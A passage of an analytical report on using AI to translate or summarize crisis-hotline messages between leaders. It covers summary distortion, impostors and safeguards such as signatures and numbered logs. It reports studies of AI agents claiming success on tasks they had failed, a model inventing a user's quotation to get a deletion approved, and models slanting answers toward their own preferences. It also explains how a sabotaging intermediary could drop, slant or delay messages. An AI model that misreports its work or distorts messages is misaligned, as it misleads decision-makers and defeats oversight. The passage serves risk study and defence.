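The radiology column is a better guide to crisis messages than the news column, because a message like Kosygin's would not be summarized in newspaper style. Most models raised certainty more often than they lowered it, but in the news task GPT-5.4 lowered it about twice as often as it raised it. An adviser who assumed that every model overstates certainty would therefore sometimes correct in the wrong direction.

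The models changed the certainty of statements less often when they worked on whole documents, in tasks that included summarizing. They changed it in 15–25% of the claims from academic abstracts and 2–5% of the sentences from radiology reports. These numbers are less reliable because the researchers did not check their document-level scoring as carefully against human opinion.

Repeated rewriting made the problem worse in the medical texts. Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the certainty of 20% of radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. A message could go through a similar chain if an embassy, a desk officer and the White House staff each asked a model to tidy up the previous version.

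Researchers disagree about how to avoid the problem. Peters and Chin-Yee found far fewer broad conclusions when a model was at its least random setting, and they recommend using it, but the newer study by Belem and colleagues found that this setting increased distortion. In that study, telling models to preserve meaning and certainty reduced the share of paraphrased science findings that were distorted, but only from 51% to 40%. The two studies measured different things in different models, so a government would have to test its own model on its own kind of messages.

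*Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026), which used Japanese YouTube videos, found that summarizing a transcript removed conversational hedges more than formal ones. If that holds for diplomacy, a summary is more likely to drop the "I think" in a leader's telephone call than the "it is possible that" in a letter.

### News answers and outdated error rates

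*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (EBU, 2025) is a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries graded more than 3,000 answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. The study reported that 45% of answers had at least one significant issue, 31% had serious sourcing problems and 20% had major accuracy problems. The 45% figure is often quoted as the share of answers that get the news wrong.

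The 45% figure is a poor estimate of how often a model would garble a hotline message, because the assistants had to find the news before describing it, whereas a duty officer would give the model the whole text. Sourcing was the largest problem, and much of it came from Gemini, which had significant sourcing issues in 72% of its answers, according to the EBU and BBC. The 20% figure is a better estimate, though it includes outdated information. Results were also improving. ASIS, an association of security professionals, notes that significant issues in answers to the BBC's questions fell from 51% in an earlier round to 37%.

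Some older figures are misleading in the other direction. In August 2025, the best models on a leaderboard run by Vectara, an AI company, had "hallucination rates" of about 0.6–1.1%. The test measured unsupported content in summaries of under 100 words and did not count omissions. Vectara has since replaced it with a harder one. On another test, the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reported rates from 6% to 21% for models from 2024 and 2025. Neither these rates nor Peters and Chin-Yee's figures for ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek describe current models, and even Belem and colleagues' models now have successors.

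Tests on diplomatic text would be more useful than tests on clinical notes, but Pozniak and Sania (2026) screened 79,954 records for *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* and found only 12 papers that evaluated AI on foreign-policy work. An older test on intelligence analysis, *LLM Augmentations to support Analytical Reasoning over Multiple Documents* (2024), found that models summarized well but reasoned poorly, though those models are now long out of date. Clinical notes are the closest well-studied substitute for now. As with crisis messages, leaving out one condition can change what the reader should do, but doctors rarely write ambiguously on purpose.

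### Kosygin's threat in one sentence

The full text of Kosygin's hotline threat to Johnson on 10 June 1967, which Jewish Virtual Library reprints, also contains cooperative language. After asking Johnson to demand that Israel halt, Kosygin added, "On our part, we will do the same." He said that some powers would benefit from a Soviet–American clash, which implies that Moscow and Washington would not. He ended with "Please give me your views."

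The following summary is the author's illustration, not a model's output:

"Kosygin warns that unless Israel stops fighting within hours, the Soviet Union will act on its own, including militarily, and may clash with the United States."

The message supports every part of that sentence, which even keeps the "unless" and the "may", so a check for added or altered content should pass it. But the two versions would encourage a reader to do different things.

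| Johnson's question | Full message | One-sentence summary |
|---|---|---|
| What does Kosygin want from me? | Pressure on Israel, and an answer | Nothing in particular |
| Is he still open to discussion? | Apparently, since he asks for my views | Unclear; he may have finished talking |
| What should I do first? | Write back and call the Israelis | Ready the fleet and decide how to deter him |

A president who read only the summary might still write back, since a threat with a deadline invites some reply. Including Kosygin's request for a reply would not guarantee calm either. Brezhnev's letter of October 1973 also asked for an answer, and Kissinger took the request as a demand. But the request was the clearest sign that Kosygin had not yet made up his mind, and a reader of the summary would miss it. A checker with a written list that included requests for a reply would have caught the omission.

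The English translation has only about 180 words, which an aide could read aloud in little more than a minute, so the summary would have saved Johnson only about a minute. A summary makes more sense for a message like Khrushchev's 3,000-word letter of 1962, which would take about 20 minutes to read aloud, provided that someone then reads the full letter.

### Human staff also make mistakes

Officials summarized messages for presidents long before language models, and the Pentagon's hotline team may still telephone the gist of a message if it is urgent enough. A model's summary is therefore best compared with a tired duty officer's. A few studies provide figures for both people and machines, though not for duty officers.

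| Study | People | Models | How fair is the comparison? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters and Chin-Yee: broad conclusions in summaries of the same medical articles | Not significantly more than in the articles | 4.85 times the odds for the human summaries | Fairly good, but the people were experts writing for experts |
| Belem and colleagues: changed certainty in science news | 23.9% | 44–75% | Rough; the journalists had other aims and information |
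| Fox and colleagues: errors in clinical notes | All 98 notes had at least one material discrepancy | 31% of 565 notes had a verified failure | Poor; the two audits used different standards |

People did better in the first two comparisons. Expert writers are the right comparison for a hotline, where linguists and Soviet specialists such as Thompson did the work, but the medical writers did not have a deadline of a few hours. The third comparison shows that human work should not be treated as perfect, since the clinicians' notes averaged 7 to 11 material discrepancies each, depending on the collection. Missing facts were the most common kind in the collection with the higher average, and some notes turned a doctor's "I think" into a firm diagnosis.

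In the two studies that compared models with people on the same kind of summary or rewriting, the models did worse. The fact that people also make mistakes is therefore a weak argument for having a model summarize hotline messages. This evidence doesn't show, however, that a current model would summarize Kosygin's message worse than a linguist working at three in the morning.

### One model in many offices

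Different people usually make different mistakes. Suppose five offices each summarize the same message, and each has a 20% chance of dropping the request for a reply. If their errors are independent, all five will drop it only about once in 3,000 messages (0.2⁵ = 0.00032). Usually at least one summary includes the request, and people go back to the original because the summaries disagree. If all five offices paste the message into the same model and get the same summary, with the same 20% chance of error, they will all lose the request one time in five, and their agreement will look like confirmation that the summary is right.

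Real offices fall between these extremes. A model's wording varies between runs, and people who share a theory also make the same mistakes, as Bundy and Kissinger did when each blamed Kremlin hard-liners. But copies of one model have the same training and therefore share many biases. When Peters and Chin-Yee retested several models, their tendency to overgeneralize was stable, so running the same model again is a poor substitute for a second opinion.

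Pozniak and Sania warn that shared vendors and model families could cause such failures across ministries and even allied governments. The State Department's chatbot is already available at almost every American diplomatic post, though for unclassified work. If the British and American governments relied on the same model, a call between them to compare interpretations might only repeat the model's error.

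One advantage of a shared model is that engineers can correct a recurring problem in its summaries for every office at once. But they have to notice the problem first, and test again whenever the vendor updates the model.

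## Could an AI intermediary or an impostor deliberately mislead a leader?

If a model accidentally drops requests for a reply, engineers can repair it. A saboteur who wants those requests dropped will try to hide the pattern and look for another method after the repair. Accidental errors also occur in both routine and urgent messages, so a test on old messages gives a fair idea of how common they are. But a saboteur can pass on a thousand routine messages accurately and change the one that matters, and the same test would find nothing.

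An AI intermediary could distort messages in this way for several reasons, and the president would read the same altered sentence in each case. The model could be misaligned, meaning its training gave it aims its developers did not intend. Somebody could have tampered with its training data or instructions. Or a hostile state could control it from the start, perhaps through its supplier.

Someone has already tampered with a public chatbot's instructions. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, recall that in May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to Grok's instructions. Users noticed quickly because the claims were out of place. A change that affected only one foreign government's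 messages would be much harder to spot.

### What an intermediary can change

An intermediary can mislead a president without inventing anything, because it decides what to leave out, how to phrase the rest, when to deliver it and what other information to present with it. Deliberate omission is hard to prove, since an honest summary leaves things out too.

Slanted phrasing is almost as easy to defend. Moscow's sentence about "answering measures" could reasonably be translated mildly or harshly. An intermediary trying to provoke a confrontation could pick the harsh version every time, and a reviewer would notice something suspicious only by looking at the choices together. If honest translators picked the harsh version half the time, eight harsh choices in a row would occur by chance about once in 256 times (0.5⁸). But a crisis may not produce enough messages to reveal a pattern. Moscow sent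 only nine over the hotline during the Six-Day War.

An intermediary could mislead a leader by delaying a true message. On the last morning of the 1967 Six-Day War, Johnson reported a ceasefire to Kosygin, who began to contradict him within five minutes. If an intermediary had held that reply for an hour, Johnson would have thought until it arrived that he had met the Soviet demand, and the intermediary could have blamed the delay on a technical fault.

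The subtlest way for an AI intermediary to mislead a leader is through the context it adds to a message. For example, it might attach a note that reads, "Southland used this phrase two days before its last attack." The note could be accurate and still mislead the president if Southland has used the phrase forty other times without attacking afterward.

### When half the reassurances disappear

The earlier example, in which Northland's president starts out 60% sure of an attack, can show how much omitting messages could mislead a leader. Suppose that Southland can offer, over the hotline, to turn its fleet at the lighthouse in view of Northland's radar. A peaceful Southland would make this offer 95% of the time and an attacker 10% of the time, the same figures as for the ships that returned to port. An intermediary secretly drops half of these offers at random, whichever kind of government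 sends them, and the president receives no offer.

A president who trusts the line assumes that silence means Southland made no offer. An attacker makes none 90% of the time, and a peaceful government makes none 5% of the time:

P(attack | silence) = (0.90 × 0.60) / (0.90 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.40) = 0.54 / 0.56 ≈ 0.96

A president who allows for the suppression knows that only 5% of attackers and 47.5% of peaceful governments get an offer through. Silence therefore follows 95% of the time from an attacker and 52.5% of the time from a peaceful government:

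P(attack | silence) = (0.95 × 0.60) / (0.95 × 0.60 + 0.525 × 0.40) = 0.57 / 0.78 ≈ 0.73

The second figure is correct for this line. Of every 100 silences, about 27 come from a peaceful Southland, while the trusting president expects only about 4. The gap grows as the intermediary drops a larger share of offers.

| Offers dropped | Chance that the president hears nothing from a peaceful Southland | Belief in attack after silence, if the president trusts the line | Belief in attack after silence, if the president knows the share dropped |
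|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 96% | 96% |
| A quarter | 29% | 96% | 83% |
| Half | 53% | 96% | 73% |
| All | 100% | 96% | 60% |

The last row shows why tampering does the most harm when the president doesn't suspect it. If the president knows the line is dead, silence isn't evidence, and the belief stays at 60%. If the president thinks the line works, the same silence looks like Southland's choice and is nearly conclusive. A president who suspects tampering can also try another route, but one who trusts the line has no reason to.

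Suspecting tampering can also mislead a president. If nobody is tampering, the president should put the chance of an attack at 96% when no offer arrives, and one who stops at 73% will underestimate the danger of a real attack. When an offer does arrive, a president who suspects only suppression can still lower the belief to 14%, because the intermediary drops the same share of offers from both kinds of government. But suppose the president thinks that somebody would forge the offer in 30% of the cases where Southland sent none. An attacker's apparent chance of making the offer then rises from 10% to 37%, and the belief falls only to about 37% (0.222 / 0.608). A saboteur can therefore weaken true reassurances just by making the president suspect forgery.

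### What models have misreported to their users

Researchers have found many reports in which an AI model hid its own failure. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave 11 models 200 tasks that they had made impossible, for example by disabling the tool for reading a file. They counted a case as deception when the final report implied success but the record of the model's actions did not. With the file-reading tool disabled, GPT-4.1, the model that the State Department's chatbot adopted, failed to mention the problem in 27.5% of cases. This was the lowest rate of the 11 models, and the highest was 97.5%, for Kimi K2, a Chinese model. In other tasks, some models wrote a file themselves and presented it as the one they were supposed to download. Nobody had told the models to deceive anyone, and instructions meant to prevent deception helped only a little.

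In a crisis, if software failed to open an attachment from Moscow, a model like those in the study might confidently summarize a letter it had never read. The study is poor evidence that models intend to mislead, because its definition compares a report with a record and does not require a motive. The models it tested are also old by now.

More recent figures are lower. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, the model's final report clearly contradicted its actions in 0.18% of comparable training episodes, against 0.59% for Claude Opus 4.6. The classifier flagged only clear-cut cases, so the true rates are probably higher. In a more worrying incident from the company's own use, a deletion required the user's explicit approval, and the model supplied a quotation that the user had never written. Inventing a quotation would be about the worst thing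 a hotline intermediary could do. But the model apparently invented this one to finish the user's experiment, and the company's monitoring found no long-running strategic deception.

Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 followed instructions to assert falsehoods that seemed to do little harm more readily than recent Claude models did. This matters more for tampering than for misalignment, because the motive to mislead comes from whoever rewrites the instructions. Leaving a reassuring phrase out of a summary might also seem to do little harm.

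Some distortions fall between simple error and deliberate deception. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) found that a model's own preferences can influence its answers without the model telling the user. In one test, a user asked how many spots all living giraffes have, and mentioned that an estimate under 40 million would send money to a good cause instead of a bad one. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning moved from 54 million to 48 million, which it called an honest answer, then to 41 million, and ended at 36 million. In another test, coding agents gave higher grades to answers labeled with the name of a more capable model, although a single model had written all the answers.

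A government might ask a model how likely Southland is to attack. If training had given the model a strong preference for peace, its estimate could be too low, and if the model favored caution, the estimate could be too high. In either case, the president would not know the estimate was biased. Betley and colleagues note that the biases they measured were often small and that they tested no high-stakes tasks. A summary also leaves less room for bias than an estimate, because a reader can check the summary against its source.

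These findings suggest that a model pursuing its own aims in a foreign crisis is unlikely for now, but that a model that conceals a failure or leans slightly in one direction is quite likely. A hostile state would not need either kind of model to mislead a leader.

### Could a model argue a leader into a mistake?

An AI intermediary could add its own comments to a message and try to persuade the president directly. AI systems are very persuasive when they can write long replies quickly. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems and people argued for policies in text chats that typically lasted 14 minutes. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters did, although the debaters included four world champions and had prepared for about eight hours each. The AI replies averaged 294 words and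 appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. An AI system limited to human length and speed did no better than debaters who had trained against it.

A comment beside a hotline message would have to be short, so the AI's advantage over human experts probably does not carry over. But the trained debaters whom the slower AI matched still moved opinions by nearly 10 points. Readers were also bad at noticing falsehoods. Their belief that a partner had made things up barely correlated (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were false. The effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 within five to ten months, but a president in a crisis may decide within hours.

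Covert persuasion worked much less well than open argument in a study by Velez and colleagues, who had 3,160 people use a custom chatbot for several weeks. For one group, the chatbot spent eight weeks quietly arguing against each person's view of a universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Support moved by 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero, though a broader index showed a slight shift. In another group, one conversation in which a chatbot argued openly moved support by 21 points.

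The covert arguments failed partly because they were rare. The chatbot raised the subject in about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten people in the group never encountered it. A crisis intermediary would have more opportunities, because every message it handled would concern the crisis. But its remarks would be brief, as they were in the experiment, and people whose habits gave the chatbot more than twice as many chances to argue were no more persuaded. Participants also rated the covert chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it. An intermediary that kept nudging a president would risk a similar reaction, and the president's advisers would be looking for signs of bias.

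Neither experiment involved a person reading a short text that someone else had slanted. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) comes closer. In that study, 2,004 people saw mock search pages about disputed health topics, some with a brief AI summary that stressed either benefits or harms. Attitudes moved toward the summary's slant by about a quarter of a standard deviation, a modest amount, even though ordinary search results were on the same page. Summaries had more influence at the top of the page than in the middle. A gist that reaches the president before the full text has the same advantage of coming first. A president with strong opinions and expert advisers would probably be swayed less than a stranger with a passing interest in a health question, though no experiment has tested this.

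These studies all measure how far argument or slant can move an opinion. An intermediary that deletes Southland's offer can mislead the president without arguing, because the president will reason correctly from the remaining evidence and reach the wrong conclusion. Persuasion experiments are therefore a poor guide to deletion, which is the most dangerous thing an intermediary could do.

### Cloned voices and faked videos

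An impostor can skip the intermediary and speak to the target directly. On 16 March 2022, three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion, hackers posted a fake video of President Volodymyr Zelensky on a Ukrainian news site. In it, he appeared to tell his soldiers to lay down their arms. The video was crude, and Ukrainian officials had warned two weeks earlier that such a fake might appear. Zelensky posted a real video the same day to deny it, and there is little sign that any soldiers obeyed the fake one.

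In June 2025, an impostor posing as US Secretary of State Marco Rubio used AI and the messaging app Signal to contact three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress. Free Malaysia Today's *Rubio impersonator used AI in calls to foreign ministers* (2025), a Reuters report, cites a State Department cable of 3 July that describes two voicemails and a text message. According to the cable, the impostor probably wanted access to information or accounts. Fortune (2025) reported that the department warned all its embassies and consulates, and Bloomberg Government's *Rubio Impostor Used AI, Signal to Contact Foreign Officials* (2025) called the case the latest of several involving senior American officials. In a letter, Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP asked the department how it planned to make official messages easier to trust and what the impostor had told people.

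Impostors continued to succeed in 2026. A fake version of Singapore's prime minister joined a Zoom call and helped cheat a man out of US$3.8 million, according to Beltran's *Southeast Asia’s scammers’ new disguise?* (2026). In August, someone posing as a White House contact fooled the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, according to Dominican Republic Post's *British PM Burnham duped by White House impostor* (2026). That case is evidence that an impostor can deceive a head of government, whether or not AI was used. In October, Mexican authorities arrested a former state treasurer, his family and a bodyguard on suspicion of using cloned voices to extort judges, governors and employees of the presidency, according to Jamaica Observer's *Mexico busts extortion network that used AI to clone VIP voices* (2026).

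Most of these impostors seem to have wanted money or access, and none is known to have used a government hotline. The technique would work equally well for someone who wanted a war, and the 2008 hoax call to Pakistan's president nearly led to one without any AI. The Singapore case matters especially for leaders who talk by video, because it shows that a familiar face on a live call no longer proves who is calling. Regular contact is not a complete defense either, since a good clone would sound like the counterpart a general talks to every Tuesday.

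Fakes also give governments an excuse to dismiss genuine recordings. In late November 2026, Ernest Chernukhin of Russia's foreign ministry warned that Western deepfakes (realistic AI imitations) of Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov could have very dangerous consequences, Vesti reported. The warning may be justified, but it also makes it easier for the ministry to call an embarrassing recording fake.

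Experts worried about this before current tools existed. King's College London's *Emerging technologies could risk catastrophic nuclear escalation* (2021) describes a study led by Marina Favaro, which concluded that technologies that distort information, including deepfakes, were the most dangerous in a nuclear crisis. One fear was that fakes in classified intelligence feeds would make leaders distrust their own agencies and strike blindly. The study was a forecast based on expert opinion, and the publicly known cases since have been less dramatic.

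### Reasons for doubt

Several people normally see a hotline message before the president acts on it, so a saboteur would have to fool all of them or alter the text before any of them saw it. Catching a false translation depends on somebody reading the original. Thompson read the Russian text of Kosygin's threat in 1967 and would probably have noticed a false translation.

A peaceful Southland that sees Northland's bombers still on alert will also repeat its message. If an intermediary had a 50% chance of dropping each message at random, it would lose four in a row only about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). A deliberate saboteur would drop the repeats too, so Southland would need a different route, such as its ambassador, the UN or a public broadcast. Governments often use more than one route, as Washington did after the attack on the *Liberty*. A saboteur would have to control every route, or act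 when there was no time to try another.

Nobody has publicly reported that an intermediary, human or machine, sabotaged a crisis channel between leaders. This is some evidence that sabotage is difficult or unattractive, but it isn't strong. Governments have released few hotline messages, successful tampering might never be discovered, and as far as outsiders know, the intermediaries on these lines have been human linguists chosen by their own governments.

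The deceptions on record, including the Soviet report about Israeli troops in 1967, Khrushchev's promise through Bolshakov and the 2008 hoax call, began with a false message that the people in between passed on unchanged. Sending a false message is still easier than corrupting a translator, and in the next few years a leader's staff is more likely to face a convincing impostor than an AI that deliberately misleads them. The odds would change if a government passed every hotline message through a single model before anyone read it.

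## How could crisis channels be kept verbatim and authentic?

A government can avoid depending on a single model by barring all AI systems from standing between the sender's words and the leader who receives them. The leader would then get every message in the sender's exact words, with the original text attached to any translation. In practice, this takes six smaller rules, some of which also guard against impostors.

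1. The original text travels with every translation, all the way to the leader.
2. Two human translators work separately, and neither sees the other's version until both have finished.
3. A machine may check the result afterward, under a label that says a machine did it.
4. The sender signs each message cryptographically.
5. Both governments keep numbered logs that they can compare.
6. Both governments rehearse, and the people who would make the decisions take part.

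### Two translators and a machine

Washington and Moscow can preserve the original wording of hotline messages with almost no extra effort, because each has written in its own language since 1963. This let Llewellyn Thompson check the Russian text of a Soviet message for the word "military" in 1967.

A second translator helps less than one might expect, because some wordings mislead both translators. If each made a serious mistake in 2 of every 100 messages, and their mistakes were independent, both would get the same message wrong only once in 2,500 (0.02 × 0.02). When only one was wrong, their translations would differ and someone would check the original. But if half of each translator's mistakes came from wordings that mislead both, they would get the same message wrong about once in 100, and the second translator would catch only half of the first one's mistakes.

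Machine translation may have trouble with different wordings than human translators do, which is a good reason to allow it as a check. It should come last, because a translator who starts from a machine draft will tend to keep its wording. A linguist should decide what to do about each problem it flags, since most may be false alarms.

### Signatures and logs

The one-time tapes of 1963 kept messages secret but did not fully protect them from changes. A saboteur on the cable who guessed exactly where the word "south" stood could have turned it into "north" without knowing the tape's random bits, *k*:

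(south ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (south ⊕ north) = north ⊕ *k*

The receiving machine would have removed *k* and printed "north." There is no sign that anyone tried this, but a modern line should prevent it.

A digital signature can show that a message came from the holder of a particular secret key and was not altered on the way. The sender's computer reduces the message to a fingerprint, a number that changes unpredictably if anyone alters a single letter, and transforms it with the secret key. The receiver reverses the transformation with a matching public key and compares the result with the fingerprint of the text that arrived. In RSA, an older method, the signature of a fingerprint *h* is *s* = *hᵈ* mod *n*, where *d* is the secret exponent and "mod *n*" means the remainder after dividing by *n*. The receiver uses the public exponent *e* to check that *sᵉ* mod *n* = *h*.

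With the small example values *n* = 33, *d* = 7 and *e* = 3, a message with fingerprint 5 gets the signature 14, because 5⁷ divided by 33 leaves a remainder of 14. The receiver checks that 14³ divided by 33 leaves a remainder of 5, which matches the fingerprint, so the message passes. If a saboteur changes "south" to "north" and the fingerprint becomes 8, the old signature still gives 5, so the message fails. Real keys have hundreds of digits, and a new line should use a method designed to resist quantum computers. Embassies could hand over the public keys, as they once delivered the tapes.

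A valid signature proves that somebody with the secret key approved the original text, but not that the president did or that any translation the receiving government makes later is accurate.

Signatures also make a message hard to disown, which leaders sometimes want to do. Robert Kennedy handed back Khrushchev's letter about the missiles in Turkey because it put a secret promise in writing. Cryptography can partly solve this problem. If both governments share a secret key and use it to compute a code for each message, the recipient can tell that a message is genuine but cannot prove it to anyone else, because the recipient could have computed the code too.

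Numbering the messages in the logs helps reveal deletions. If message 7 arrives right after message 5, message 6 is missing. A saboteur who removes the latest message leaves no gap until the next one, so each hourly test should state the number of the last real message. Northland's president would then learn within an hour that an offer from Southland had gone missing, instead of taking the silence for a refusal. The president's own staff must see the count, because a saboteur inside Northland's government could withhold a message after it reached the terminal. The logs at the two terminals would then match even though the president had never seen the message.

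### How much time a summary saves

The hotline messages of June 1967 were short enough to read in full, so they do not support the usual argument for summaries, that a president in a crisis has no time to read. No message ran over 500 words, which takes about two minutes to read at an ordinary speed of 240 words a minute. All 20 messages, sent over six days, came to roughly 2,700 words, or about eleven minutes of reading.

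Most of the delay in replying came from things other than reading the full message. On the last morning of the Six-Day War, Johnson's answer came 51 minutes after Kosygin's threat, which took less than a minute to read, so a summary would have saved almost no time.

Governments could avoid the delay that long letters cause by keeping crisis messages under 500 words and putting details in an attachment. Any government can do this with its own messages, and a writer who has to be brief also has to decide what the main point is.

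### Where the rule is hard to keep

The most serious objection is that a missile may arrive before the translators finish. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast can take 10 to 15. Kosygin's threat took 17 minutes to reach Johnson, even with only a sight translation. Email would remove about four of those minutes, but that would still leave too little time to answer before a submarine's missile lands.

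The numbered emergency messages of 1977 partly meet this objection because they need no human or machine translation, but they cannot cover everything a leader might want to say. If a warning system shows missiles in flight and no linguist has finished translating a message, an unchecked machine translation is probably better than nothing, as long as it is labeled as unchecked and sent with the original. This exception should be narrow, because an impostor or saboteur would have good reason to make a message look urgent.

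A second difficulty is finding enough linguists with security clearances. Staffing one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or about five people, allowing for leave. Keeping two translators on duty in each of five languages would take around 50 people. The United States can staff that, and the Pentagon already has six teams of two on the Moscow line. A small foreign ministry probably cannot, and would have to keep its second translator on call at home.

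Several governments may also write at once. Bunn expects that future conflicts between nuclear-armed states may involve more than two parties. If the leaders of eight other nuclear powers each sent 150 words an hour, the president could read all 1,200 words in five minutes, but translating them would be much harder. Software could safely sort the messages by sender and time of arrival, but software that ranked them by importance could hold back a crucial message.

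Finally, advisers will use AI on the text anyway. Staff across the State Department and the Pentagon already have chatbots, though for unclassified work, and a ban would mostly lead people to hide their use. It seems more realistic to have the president read the full translation before hearing any interpretations. An adviser who makes a claim about the message would then have to quote the words that support it and say whether AI suggested the claim. This would not stop several advisers from repeating one model's mistake, but it would make the mistake easier to notice.

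### What the Institute for Security and Technology proposes

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a California think tank, has studied weak points in crisis lines for several years. *To the Point of Failure* (Walker and Wehsener, 2022) covers political as well as technical failures and notes that some nuclear rivals may have no direct line at all. *Strengthening Resilience in 21st Century Crisis Communications* (Wehsener and Mishra, 2023) draws on a London workshop of diplomats and engineers. *Lost Signals* (Murphy, November 2026) concentrates on the threat from new technologies.

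*Securing the Signal* (Steins, 2025) contains the most specific proposals. It starts from four dangers: unclear rules for using a line, deliberate silence or threats, AI impersonation, and attacks that disable the line.

| Remedy | Danger it addresses | Drawback that Steins sees |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary norms, such as answering at any hour | Threats, silence and unclear rules | Slow progress between governments that distrust each other |
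| Regular exercises, and notices of events such as missile tests | Unfamiliar or unused channels | May expose sensitive military activity |
| A network hardened against electromagnetic pulses | Sabotage and nuclear effects | High cost; a rival may see it as preparation for war |
| Biometric checks on the sender | Deepfakes and impostors | Privacy, political resistance and incompatible systems |

Steins's example of unclear rules is the line that American and Russian officers used to keep their forces apart in Syria. In this account, Russia began sending vague threats over the line, warned the Americans to leave a position, misread their refusal and attacked, and dozens of Russians died. This appears to be the battle near Khasham in February 2018. James Mattis, then US secretary of defense, told the Senate that the Russian command had assured the Americans that the attackers were not its people.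 If so, part of the problem was what Moscow was willing to admit, which a signature or a second translator would not have fixed.

Steins rates voiceprints as a biometric check that different countries could easily adopt but that is also easy to misuse, iris scans as more secure but harder to agree on, and fingerprints as fairly good on both counts. A leader is unlikely to give an adversary a copy of his fingerprint, but his own device could check the print and then release the key that signs the message, much as a phone does before a payment. This would stop an impostor or a rogue officer, but not a government that wanted to send a message in its president's name without him, because that government controls the scanner.

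The same report suggests preset codes for particular messages, such as "No launch detected." These resemble the codes of 1977.

### CATALINK

IST's largest project is CATALINK, a proposed crisis system connecting the leaders of all nuclear-armed states. The idea comes from a 2020 workshop report, published with the Nautilus Institute, which warned that the systems nine nuclear commanders rely on were increasingly vulnerable to digital attack. The report called for a simple device with few components, which governments would adopt voluntarily and use alongside their existing hotlines. A simple device is easier for rival engineers to inspect and leaves fewer places to hide a flaw.

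*Crossed Wires and Rising Escalations* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) describes a crisis communications system with three parts. A leader writes a message on the Puck, a basic secure messaging device, and the Broker connects the Puck to the transmission network. That network, the Resilient Omnifrequency Crisis Communications System (ROCCS), would always be running. Its many stations pass messages to one another in a mesh, so a message can take a different path when a station fails. Steins's hardened mesh would combine satellite links, slow radio relays and ground stations that can work without GPS or the internet.

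A shared mesh network suits a crisis with many parties. Connecting nine leaders in pairs takes 36 hotlines (9 × 8 / 2), while a mesh needs only nine connections. A mesh is also harder to disable. If a message had three independent routes, each with a 30% chance of failing, all three would fail 2.7% of the time (0.3³). But a nuclear explosion could knock out several routes together, so the real chance of losing all three would be higher.

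IST ran an exercise on this problem in Geneva on 18 February 2026, with four fictional nuclear states. First, damage to undersea cables cut off the internet and secure military lines, and then more failures followed. The players increasingly could not tell deliberate deception from an accidental fault. Some turned to social media and public speeches, which created new doubts about who was speaking and whether to believe them. Intermediaries and diplomats could help authenticate messages but risked taking too long. An exercise with invented countries is weak evidence of how real leaders would behave, but it shows why signatures and message numbers are useful, since they would have settled some of the questions the players argued about.

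The workshop's participants wanted cryptographic information at every stage of a message's journey. IST supports this with the case of a Russian prankster who phoned Poland's president, Andrzej Duda, posing as the UN Secretary-General. IST calls this a deepfake, but most accounts of the 2020 call describe ordinary mimicry. The case for authentication is equally strong either way, because an impersonator reached the president.

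IST's description of CATALINK covers how messages travel but not who translates them. A leader in Pyongyang and a leader in Paris would still need somebody to translate between Korean and French. Designers will be tempted to build machine translation into the Puck, because most of its appeal is that leaders can use it without staff. That would break the verbatim rule, which forbids putting an AI system at that point in the channel. A safer Puck would show the original message and send a copy to the leader's linguists at the same time.

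The system also could not make anyone answer or believe a message, so even a perfect network would not have changed Wei Fenghe's mind about the balloon. David Helvey, a former Pentagon official who spoke at the Geneva workshop, stressed that a line depends on people who have permission to speak before the crisis starts.

It is also unclear whether the nuclear powers would join. In March 2026 IST still called CATALINK a blueprint, and its named supporters were the Swiss and German foreign ministries, neither of which represents a nuclear power. Israel has a particular reason to stay out, because it neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons, and accepting a Puck would come close to confirming that it has them.

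### What governments have promised

Governments have promised several times to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons or military AI. In September 2024, a summit on military AI in Seoul adopted a legally nonbinding "Blueprint for Action" that China did not sign, Fortune (2024) reported. Two months later, President Biden and Xi Jinping "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons," according to the White House, as quoted in Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, called the principle "a good place to start" and said that neither country had been about to give AI control of its weapons, according to The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won't give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024).

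The understanding that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen in November 2026 is broader but vaguer. Lawder and Chiacu reported that, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved." Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how this would work.

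| Commitment | What it covers | Does it reach translation or summaries? |
|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's nuclear decisions | Arguably, through "informing" |
| Seoul blueprint, September 2024 | Nearly the same wording, for all states that endorse it | Arguably, but not for China |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
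| US–China statements, September 2026 | A channel for AI incidents and a planned military memorandum | Not in the published wording |
| Trump and Xi, November 2026, as Bessent described it | The launch of major military operations | No |

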